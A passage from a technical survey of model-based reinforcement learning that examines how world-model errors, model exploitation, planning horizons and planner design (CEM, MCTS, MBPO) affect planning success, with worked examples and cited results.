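$Q^\pi$ is the value of taking an action and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The factor $(P - \hat P)V^\pi$ is the error in the average value of the next state, and the inverse matrix sums these errors along the model's own rollouts. Suppose a model moves 10% of the probability from a state worth 50 to a different state. If the second state is also worth 50, the error in the average is zero. If it is worth 49, the error is 0.1, and if it is worth nothing, the error is 5. The L1 distance is 0.2 in all three cases. Confusing two neighbouring cells in a maze usually causes a small error, as in the second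 case, but the simulation lemma assumes the largest error possible for that L1 distance.

The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, even one the policy never reaches. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) adapts a bound that averages one-step errors over the states a policy visits. This bound can still be very loose, because it assumes the worst possible loss as soon as the model predicts one wrong state.

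Talvitie's example is Shooter, a game in which a ship fires at targets whose bullseyes move back and forth. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. The model with the lowest possible one-step error misplaces the bullseye and produces an image unlike any it trained on. Its next prediction is worse, and within a few steps its images no longer show intact targets, so the model is useless for planning. Another model makes the same one-step mistakes from real images, but its later predictions return to sensible images. A planner can use that model because hitting the targets doesn't require knowing where the bullseyes are. Talvitie's remedy is to train a model on its own predicted states, with the true next state as the correct answer. This works best in deterministic environments. If the environment flips a coin, the model may predict heads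 when tails came up, and the training would then penalise it even if its probabilities were perfect.

### Relevant and irrelevant errors

Wang and colleagues' two models with matched error, which had success rates of 97% and 37%, were part of an experiment with 55 models. The agent had 60 steps to reach the goal. The six relevant numbers in the state are the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The six irrelevant ones are a colour that stays fixed for the episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two moving distractors.

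Wang and colleagues defined decision-relevant prediction error, which is multi-step error with a weight $w_j$ on each number $j$ in the state:

$$\frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \sum_j w_j \big(\hat s_{t,j} - s_{t,j}\big)^2$$

The researchers averaged the prediction error over many rollouts of $H = 10$ steps. They computed a total error, which weights all twelve numbers equally, and a relevant error, which gives the irrelevant numbers zero weight. For the relevant error, they first weighted each of the six relevant numbers by how much the optimal value changed when they altered it, but equal weights worked just as well.

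Forty-eight of the models used the true rules plus random noise, with eight levels of noise on the relevant numbers and six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven were neural networks. Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. The matched pair had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152, but relevant errors of 0 and about 0.23.

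This contrast partly follows from the design, because the planner ignored the irrelevant numbers and most of the 55 models differed only in noise. The experiment is more informative about how much relevant error the planner could tolerate. The success rate stayed at 97% with noise of up to 0.10 of a cell per step, then fell to 85% at 0.20, 69% at 0.25 and 37% at 0.35.

Rounding explains this pattern. The planner rounded each predicted coordinate to the nearest cell before looking up its value, so an error of less than half a cell had no effect. If the noise simply adds up along a rollout, its spread after four steps is twice its spread after one. Noise of 0.10 then puts a coordinate in the wrong cell about 1% of the time, and noise of 0.35 does so nearly half the time, compared with 15% after a single step. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested search depths of one, two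 and four steps. Relevant noise did more harm in deeper searches, and irrelevant noise did none at any depth. The effect of prediction errors also depends on the kind of planner.

The task determines which numbers are relevant. In a second task in the same grid, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal, and entering the other cell ended the episode with a penalty. Wang and colleagues compared a model with noise on the colour and a model with noise on the flipping bit. The model with noise on the colour had a slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both models succeeded 97% of the time on the first task. On the second, the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, and the agent entered the penalty cell in 35 of its 240 episodes, while the other model stayed at 97%. Total error therefore ranked the models in the wrong order on the second task. Wang and colleagues describe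 this as a reversal of the ranking, which is less exact because the models had tied on the first task.

Using this measure requires knowing which numbers are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from exploratory data, but the estimates put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. A single mistake, counting the colour as relevant in the first task, weakened the correlation across the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45.

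### Learned models that low relevant error did not save

The seven neural networks fit the pattern much less closely. Wang and colleagues trained them on a mixture of random and near-optimal play. They varied the amount of data and which errors the training penalised most. The planner searched two steps ahead.

| Training | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 transitions, extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
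| 20,000 transitions, equal weights | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| 12,000 transitions, equal weights | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |
| 4,000 transitions, equal weights | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 20,000 transitions, less weight on relevant numbers | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40% |
| 20,000 transitions, more weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| 20,000 transitions, relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

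The model trained only on the relevant numbers had the lowest error on them but succeeded only 4% of the time, while the model with the highest error on them succeeded 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% result to rollouts that drifted away from the training data. They had measured the errors on actions from the same mixture of play that produced the training data, but the planner chose its own actions. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that low error on the relevant numbers isn't sufficient for successful planning.

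A separate network failed for a different reason. Wang and colleagues trained it on 12,000 transitions of random play, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for the number that records whether the agent is carrying it. The door opens only if this number is above 0.5, so it stayed shut in every future the network predicted. The agent wandered on its own side of the wall and succeeded 0% of the time.

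The average error did not reveal this failure. For the carrying number it was 0.070, slightly below the 0.080 of a network trained on the mixed data. An episode contains at most one pickup, so a model can get every pickup wrong and still have a low average error. A lack of noise during planning may also explain part of the failure. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the other networks' predictions, because otherwise the agent tended to move in circles, but they did not add it to this network's. Giving pickups and door openings extra weight in training produced the best success rate in the table, but the difference from equal weights is well within the variation between training runs.

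### Measuring the ranking itself

If the ranking of actions is what matters, we can measure it directly. *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) does this in Push-T, a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A small network both proposes actions and predicts their results. The planner makes 256 variations of the proposed 12-step plan, scores each by the predicted distance from the block to the target, and executes the first action of the best plan.

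Pandya trained one group of networks on 164 demonstrations. A second group also learned from simulated branches, which showed what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted slightly differently. The two groups were equally accurate on recorded actions from demonstrations that neither had seen, but on random actions, the branch data halved the error in the block's predicted position.

The branches also improved the ranking of plans, raising the rank correlation between predicted and true scores from 0.49 to 0.80. With them, the selected plan fell short of the best of the 256 by 2.8 points instead of 7.6, and the agent covered 78% of the target instead of 44%. A test on recorded actions alone would have missed this difference, because a planner also needs predictions for actions that the demonstrator did not take.

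Pandya then replaced parts of the branch-trained system with the true simulator. Scoring the network's proposed plans exactly raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points. Using exact states to propose plans, while the network still scored them, gave no detectable gain. So errors in ranking the plans reduced performance, at least in this task. However, planning with the branch-trained network covered no more of the target than a policy that imitated the demonstrations, as both reached 78%.

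Even with the branch data, the plans the planner selected had a predicted progress of 10.9 pixels on average but achieved only 1.2. This gap is partly an effect of selection. If 100 plans are equally good and each predicted score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, warn that planners actively find the places where a model is too optimistic, which is known as model exploitation. A model with better average accuracy can therefore still fail badly on the plans the planner picks.

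### When two models disagree about policies

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation as a reversed preference. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the true transitions $T$, averaged over the starting states, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its value under the model's transitions $\hat T$. The model is exploitable if the set of available policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

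$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

An agent that trusts the model would prefer $\pi'$, although $\pi$ is actually better. This is the two-action example again, with whole policies in place of actions.

Their main theorem is that such a pair nearly always exists when the set of policies is large. The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Such a set contains a reversal unless the model and the environment rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

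A model can be right that each of two changes to a policy helps and still rank policies incorrectly, because it is wrong about which change helps more. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of a particular action in each of two states, and suppose that small changes $dx$ and $dy$ raise the true value by $2\,dx + dy$ and the predicted value by $dx + 2\,dy$. If the agent raises $x$ by 0.01 and lowers $y$ by 0.01, the true value rises by 0.01 but the predicted value falls by 0.01. To rule out such reversals, the true and predicted values must have the same direction of steepest improvement at every policy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a model meeting this condition ranks all policies correctly.

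The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best value, or to the set of nearly deterministic policies. But it only shows that a reversal exists. The reversal may be as small as the 0.01 in the example, and the planner may never compare the two policies involved.

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets either, and many planners choose from a finite set, such as all action sequences of a certain length. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition that separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones. In one of their examples, with two states and three policies, every possible model ranks the policies correctly, so exploitation can't occur.

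### The link to reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an agent raises the score it was given to maximize while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined it as a case where one policy scores higher than another under one reward function but lower under a second. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the same definition, but keep the reward fixed and change the transitions. Their theorem covers both cases and implies the earlier result that hacking is unavoidable on large policy sets.

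They also show that every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. For a reversed pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$, they count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the true environment, discounting later visits. They then define a new reward as the counts for $\pi'$ minus the counts for $\pi$. Under this reward, $\pi'$ beats $\pi$ by the sum of the squared differences between these counts, which is always positive, while the original reward still favours $\pi$.

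The conversion does not work in the other direction. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and another gives 1 for pressing the right button. An agent that optimises the wrong one gets nothing under the other. But neither reward depends on the state, so a wrong transition model cannot change the value of any policy, and the agent has no model error to exploit. The two problems also differ when the set of policies is finite. Apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that never reverses a preference between policies, but no such guarantee exists for transition models.

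### The safe horizon

Small reversals do little harm, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also asked when large ones are impossible. They call a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the environment and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. This requires the model's value errors on the two policies to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one error must exceed $\varepsilon$. A model therefore cannot be $\varepsilon$-exploitable if Lobel and Parr's bound on its value error is at most $\varepsilon$.

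Let $\delta$ be the largest fraction of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, which is half the L1 distance. Solving for the discount gives the safe horizon:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta} + (1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right)$$

The model is safe up to $\varepsilon$ if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $H$. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still carry much weight, and it can differ from the planning horizon.

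For the model in the worked example, $\delta = 0.005$. If the designer can tolerate reversals of up to 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is about 15. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon is 100, and the guarantee rules out only reversals larger than 33.1. Making the model ten times as accurate only roughly triples the safe horizon for reversals of up to 1, from about 15 to about 46. A simpler rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, gives a slightly shorter horizon that is also safe.

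The formula is exact for the worst case, which may be far from the typical case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it in a three-state environment with $\gamma = 0.9$, where values go up to 10 and the policies differ in a single probability. One model ranked all of these policies correctly, but the formula could rule out only reversals larger than 5.58. Two others did produce reversals, the largest being 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula gave limits of 8.79 and 8.52.

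The theory also leaves out many conditions that arise in practice. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, an agent that can see the whole state, and a model with the correct reward function. It doesn't account for planners that correct course by replanning after each step. Using the safe horizon also requires a limit on the error for every state and action, but tests usually provide an average over recorded data.

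The need for such a limit is a serious problem in deterministic games like Sokoban. If a deterministic model predicts even one wrong next state, it puts all of the probability on the wrong state, so $\delta = 1$ and the formula reduces to $H = 1 + \varepsilon$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is two steps, however rare the mistake is. Yet Dittadi and colleagues' breadth-first search could still solve a long level with such a model if the solution it found avoided the mistake.

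## Why some planners need a more accurate model than others

A guarantee such as the safe horizon must hold for every way of using a model, but each planner uses the model in only one way.

Four properties of a planner affect how accurate its model must be. If the planner predicts more steps ahead, errors compound over more steps. If it compares more candidate plans, it is more likely to find one the model overrates. If it considers unusual actions, it relies on predictions for which the model had little training data. If the agent acts for longer without a new observation, it takes longer to correct for a wrong prediction.

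| Planner | Steps imagined | Candidates compared | Distance from training data | Next real observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Up to a depth limit or a solution | Every action sequence | No limit | After one move or the whole plan |
| RHEA | Fixed, 40 in the Sokoban tests | Dozens to thousands | No limit | After one move |
| CEM without replanning | Fixed, often 5 to 30 | Often thousands | Averaging the best plans keeps it moderate | After the whole plan |
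| MPC with CEM | The same | The same | The same | After one or a few steps |
| MCTS with a policy prior | Deepest along promising lines | 50 to 800 simulations in MuZero | Close to the policy's usual actions | After one move |
| Background planning with short rollouts | Often 1 to 15 | None at decision time | Close to recorded states | After one move, but errors stay in the policy |

### Picking the best-looking plan

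The more plans a planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks. If the plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average overestimate rises from about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 plans to $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000. For $N$ plans, this average never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

The overestimate does no harm here because the plans are equally good. If their true returns also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, then on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the chosen plan's predicted advantage over a typical plan is real. When $\tau=\sigma$, that fraction is half, so the best-looking of 10 plans appears $2.2\sigma$ better than a typical plan and is really $1.1\sigma$ better. For 1,000 plans, the figures are $4.6\sigma$ and $2.3\sigma$. The larger search therefore overestimates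 its chosen plan by more, but still finds a better plan on average.

A larger search can lead to a worse choice when the model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the model predicts one familiar plan exactly. The unfamiliar plans are all actually worse by $2\sigma$, and the model's errors on them have standard deviation $\sigma$. With 10 unfamiliar plans, at least one looks better than the familiar plan 21% of the time. This happens 90% of the time with 100 plans and is practically certain with 1,000.

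Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, observed something similar in Push-T, the block-pushing task. They gave the same learned model to two planners. CEM executed the average of its best-scoring plans, and the other executed the single plan with the best predicted score. Both repeated each chosen action for five steps. These five-step movements went outside the range of the training data 35.4% of the time with the single best plans and 0.7% of the time with the averaged plans.

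The model scored plans by a cost that measures the distance to the goal. For the single best plans, the median predicted cost was 0.132, but the median cost of the states they reached was 0.535, four times as high. For the averaged plans, the median predicted cost was 0.075 and the median cost reached was 0.081. CEM, which averages plans, solved 21 of 24 tasks, while the planner that used the single best plan solved 6. The planners also search differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

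### Searching over whole action sequences

The selection effect is usually smaller in exhaustive search than with the same number of independent plans, because sequences that begin with the same moves share the errors on those moves. But exhaustive search tries unfamiliar actions as well as familiar ones, so it will find any overrated state within its depth limit.

In a puzzle with a definite goal, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Breadth-first search returns the shortest path that reaches the goal in the model. If one wrong transition lets the player walk through a wall and this shortens the route, the search will return that impossible route. An error that blocks an open passage is less harmful, because the search may find a way around it.

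RHEA and CEM test only a sample of the possible action sequences. RHEA can keep a sequence with an extreme or unusual action if the model scores it highly, while CEM's averaging tends to cancel such actions out. Both can replan after every move, which limits how long the agent follows a bad prediction.

Replanning helps more in some tasks than in others. Yin and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of planning, and the agent executed its whole plan in each round. In two navigation tasks, the standard planner's failures fell from 179 of 600 episodes after the first round to 33 after the third. In Push-T, failures with one of the models fell only from 23 to 19 of 150. A bad push may leave the block in a worse position, while an agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can usually go back.

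Replanning also can't make up for a rollout that is too short. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested CEM on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. When the planner received only the first observation and then planned from its own predictions, it succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts. Replanning from a new observation after every step raised this to 30%. With 30-step rollouts, which were long enough to reach many of the goals, the same change raised success from 36% to 52%.

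### How a policy prior limits the search

MCTS with a policy prior uses a rule called pUCT to choose which action to simulate next. The version in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, picks the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

As before, $Q$ is the average return, $P$ is the prior and $N$ is the simulation count, but MuZero rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, the logarithm stays close to zero for the first few hundred simulations.

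Take a state with ten actions. The prior gives one of them a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each. Suppose the search values the familiar action at 0.5 and, like MuZero, starts untried actions at zero. By this rule, it first tries one of the other nine after about 1,600 simulations. With a prior of 0.1 for every action, it would try a second action after 18. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games, so at either setting it would never simulate the nine unfamiliar actions. If the model overrates one of them, the error cannot affect the move. (In training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior, which gives such actions a chance.)

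*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this behaviour as a trade-off. The shares of simulations that go to each action approximately solve

$$\max_y\; \sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here $y$ is a probability distribution over the actions, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The KL divergence measures how much $y$ differs from the prior $P$, and is zero when they are the same. The search therefore favors high predicted returns but penalizes departures from the prior. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the search reproduces the prior when $c$ is very large, and takes the action with the highest estimated value when $c$ is near zero.

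The penalty weakens as the search gets longer. With $c=1.25$ and ten actions, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.15 after 50 simulations and 0.04 after 800, so a longer search depends more on the model's predictions. In MuZero's tests on Go, play kept improving with extra search, up to about 100 times the amount used in training. In Atari games, scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly, presumably because the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

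A prior may also steer the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts more accurately. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) suggests that MuZero's prior does this because it imitates the behaviour that produced the training data. But a strong prior can also keep the search from finding a good action that the policy rarely takes.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar restriction to continuous robot actions. Its planner starts CEM from the action that an existing robot policy proposes, and varies that action only along combinations of movements that are common in recorded data, because implausible actions lead to prediction errors that the planner can exploit. The planner takes over only when a separate network detects that the robot has stopped making progress. Average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 72.6% to 81.5%.

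Alrasheed and colleagues restricted the search further by letting the model choose among eight action sequences proposed by a policy. Success rose from 65% to 77% when the planner also had nearby subgoals. On seven of the tasks, the model achieved 82% of the improvement that the true simulator gave, and success stopped rising beyond 16 proposals. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the model because the policy proposed no good sequences.

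### Why a less accurate model calls for a shorter horizon

When Lucas and colleagues tuned their planner for the Game of Life game, shorter plans worked better with the incomplete model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) attributes this kind of result to overfitting, in which a method fits chance patterns in a small sample.

The discount $\gamma$ that a planner uses can differ from the discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that defines the task. A lower $\gamma$ gives a shorter effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0$ the planner considers only the immediate reward, so errors in predicted next states can't change its choice. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the transitions. With 10 states and 2 actions, there is some $\gamma$ below 1 at which at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could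 be best, unless the highest immediate reward is the same in every state. A planner with a small sample can then pick a poor policy because a few lucky transitions made it look good.

Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and estimates the transitions from $n$ samples of each action in each state. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, its loss in value is at most

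$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\alpha}}$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which rises with $\gamma$. Going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $0.99$ multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100. Because the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting this would take 10,000 times as much data, even if $|\Pi_\gamma|$ did not grow. The bound often exceeds the largest possible loss, so it is useful for explaining the trade-off but not for setting $\gamma$.

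Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. They estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short trajectories of random play and planned with different discount factors. The true discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below 0.65, a horizon of fewer than three steps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that intermediate discount factors worked best, and that the best value rose as the model became more accurate.

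Short horizons work well in these environments because every action in every state has a reward drawn from the same range. A planner that looks two steps ahead can find good rewards here, but it would find none in a maze with a single reward at the exit.

The same trade-off appears even with an accurate simulator when the planner can sample only part of the tree. Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search on RockSample, a task in which a rover decides which rocks to collect, using 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 sampled trajectories. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

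One way to choose the discount in practice is to split the data into three parts, plan with a model built from two of them, and evaluate the resulting policy in a model built from the third. In experiments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount for each amount of data.

### Learning from imagined experience

Long rollouts are risky in background planning too, because the policy learns from whatever the model generates. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. Each rollout starts from a state the agent actually visited and follows the current policy for $k$ imagined steps. A standard reinforcement learning method then trains the policy on the imagined transitions.

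The rollout length $k$ involves a trade-off similar to Jiang and colleagues'. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error under the current policy. Both count the fraction of probability that is in the wrong place. After combining two terms, Janner and colleagues' lower bound on the policy's true return is

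$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_k(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $J_k(\pi)$ is the return estimated from $k$-step rollouts and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Longer rollouts show more of what the new policy would do, which shrinks the first term in the bracket, but they also accumulate more model error. The penalty is smallest when $\gamma^k$ is roughly $\epsilon_m/\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, this gives about 70 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. If the model's error is larger than the change in the policy, the formula recommends not using the model at all.

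In experiments with simulated walking robots, MBPO matched good model-free methods, which learn without a forward model, with much less real experience. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, reached after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, MBPO did best when its rollouts lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training, though keeping them at one step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

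The policy also did not appear to exploit the model's errors. Its returns in the Hopper model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts may not be the only reason, because MBPO also picked one of several neural networks at random for each prediction.

Short rollouts don't protect against an error at an important step. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a small task called Go-Right. The agent is penalized for each of ten steps along a hallway and wins a prize at the end if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. The light's next level depends on its current and previous levels, but the model uses only the current one, so it cannot predict when the agent will win.

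Two indicator lights switch on when the agent wins. The model predicts an average brightness of one third for each, which never occurs in the real task and which counts as "off" in the agent's value table, so the agent never wins in the model. The agent failed to learn a good policy even with only one imagined step, although a model-free method learned to walk to the prize. If the agent had been planning at decision time, a new observation would have corrected the lights, but here the wrong outcome had already affected the values.

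### Models trained to be useful

Inaccurate predictions can still be useful training data. In *Should Models Be Accurate?*, Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to speed up learning without requiring its predictions to match the environment. They argue that perfect accuracy is impossible in a complex world, that planning does not require it, and that the most accurate model may not be the most useful one. For example, if several states have the same value and lead to the same places, a model that treats them as one state can update all their values at once, while an accurate model would need a separate update for each.

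The SynthDyna method uses a neural network that turns random noise into an imagined transition. The agent updates its value function on several of these transitions, then measures the remaining error on a real one. Training adjusts the network to reduce this error, so the network learns to produce whatever transitions most improve the value function.

The researchers tested SynthDyna in a windy hallway of 6 by 3 cells, where the location and sign of the reward changed every 300 episodes. Replaying all past experience worked worst, because much of it came from the other reward setting. A stronger method replayed only transitions that the researchers had picked out by hand because they stayed valid after a switch. SynthDyna's value estimates had a lower average error than those of either method.

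This is one tiny environment, and the agent estimated the values of a fixed policy rather than choosing actions. The imagined transitions are also useful only for training that kind of value function. If a planner used them to find a route through the hallway, that route might not exist.

### Using the model only where it is reliable

An error-aware planner estimates how reliable each prediction is and relies on the model only where it seems accurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this by varying the planning horizon by state. The agent learns how much error builds up in rollouts near each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate.

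Talvitie and colleagues had the agent estimate an action's value from rollouts of several lengths. The agent assigns the estimate from each length $i$ an uncertainty $u_i$ and averages the estimates with weights proportional to $e^{-u_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly uncertainty lowers a weight. The estimate with no imagined steps has an uncertainty of zero. If the only other estimate has an uncertainty of 1 and $\tau=0.5$, the first gets 88% of the weight and the other gets 12%. When every imagined estimate is very uncertain, the agent learns almost entirely from real experience.

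Measuring the uncertainty is hard. One method, STEVE, trains several models and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of error. But if all the models lack the same information, they may all make the same wrong prediction. Another approach has a single model predict the variance of the next state. In Go-Right this was too cautious, because the status light is always hard to predict but has little effect on the value in most states. The agent hardly used its model and learned no faster than without one.

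Measuring the variance of the value estimates worked better in the original task but failed when Talvitie and colleagues increased the number of prize lights from two to ten. The model gave each light an independent one-in-three chance of being on, so it predicted a win with probability $1/3^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000. Sampled rollouts almost never included a win, so their value estimates varied little, and the agent gave weight to a prediction that was badly wrong.

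Their solution, bounding-box inference, tracks the lowest and highest values each part of the state could take, then calculates the range of possible value estimates, ignoring how likely each one is. A win to which the model assigns a very low probability still widens the range, so the agent gives the prediction less weight. They found that this reliably supported selective planning. The method is conservative by design, and an agent would hardly use a model whose ranges were wide everywhere.

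### Separating model failures from planner failures

Yin and colleagues separated failures caused by the model from failures caused by the planner by changing only the search. If a second planner succeeds more often with the same model, scoring rule and number of rollouts, the first planner's extra failures were avoidable, and Yin and colleagues call them search errors. Model errors are the failures that no planner could avoid under the same conditions.

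The tests used three published models, DINO-WM, DDP-WM and JEPA-WMs, on Push-T and two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. The models read actions in blocks of five. The standard CEM planner drew each action in a block independently at random, so the actions often cancelled out. The average of five independent draws with standard deviation 1 has a standard deviation of 0.45. In the Push-T training data, the average had a standard deviation of 0.89, because real movements tend to continue in the same direction.

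Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors. Allowing for chance, they estimated with 95% confidence that the share was at least 38%. The share was at least 74% on the navigation tasks and 34% on Push-T. On Wall, the new search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while switching to DDP-WM's newer predictor removed only 2.

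The model's predictions may also have been wrong in some of the 55% of failures counted as search errors. If a planner picks a plan that the model overrates, and another planner would have avoided it, the failure counts as a search error, even though a more accurate model might also have prevented it.

Alrasheed and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping the planner and replacing the learned model with the true simulator. The planner predicted five steps ahead and scored plans by how close they came to a target. With targets five steps ahead, it succeeded in 92% of episodes with the simulator and 76% with the learned model. With targets twenty steps ahead, the rates were 41% and 40%. Better predictions could therefore help with near targets but made almost no difference with far ones. Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not let the planner reach more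 distant targets.

The planner failed because closeness to the target after five steps doesn't reliably predict what happens after twenty. A robot may have to move its gripper away from an object to get into position to grasp it, and the scoring rule doesn't reward a five-step plan for this. Yin and colleagues treat the scoring rule as part of the model, so their method could class such a failure as a model error even if every prediction was correct.

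A different search can get around the same problem. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, used DINO-WM with a planner that grows a tree towards unexplored parts of the space. The tree can keep a branch that first moves away from the goal. On a real robot that pushed blocks, this planner solved 29 of 30 problems, compared with 23 for CEM. On the ten problems where the robot had to go around a block before pushing it, the planner solved nine and CEM solved five. But MCTS, another kind of tree search, did worse than CEM in simulated Push-T, solving 31 of 50 problems compared with 46.

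Imagining further ahead also helped Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, even though errors had more time to compound. With the final goal as the target, lengthening the rollout from 5 to 30 steps raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation, and to 52% with six times as much. Imagined rollouts that stopped short of the goal did more harm than the added prediction error. In Jiang and colleagues' random environments, imagining further ahead hurt because useful rewards were always nearby.

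An agent can avoid long rollouts if it has a short-term signal of progress towards a distant goal. A learned value function can provide one by estimating the return after the rollout ends. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero learned surprisingly well with only two steps of lookahead, even in 9×9 Go. Subgoals can also provide this signal. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the final goal with a series of targets five steps ahead, success with five-step rollouts rose from 30% to 76%. Those targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, and finding them without an expert is still an open problem.

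## How MuZero plans without predicting the next state, and the theory behind it

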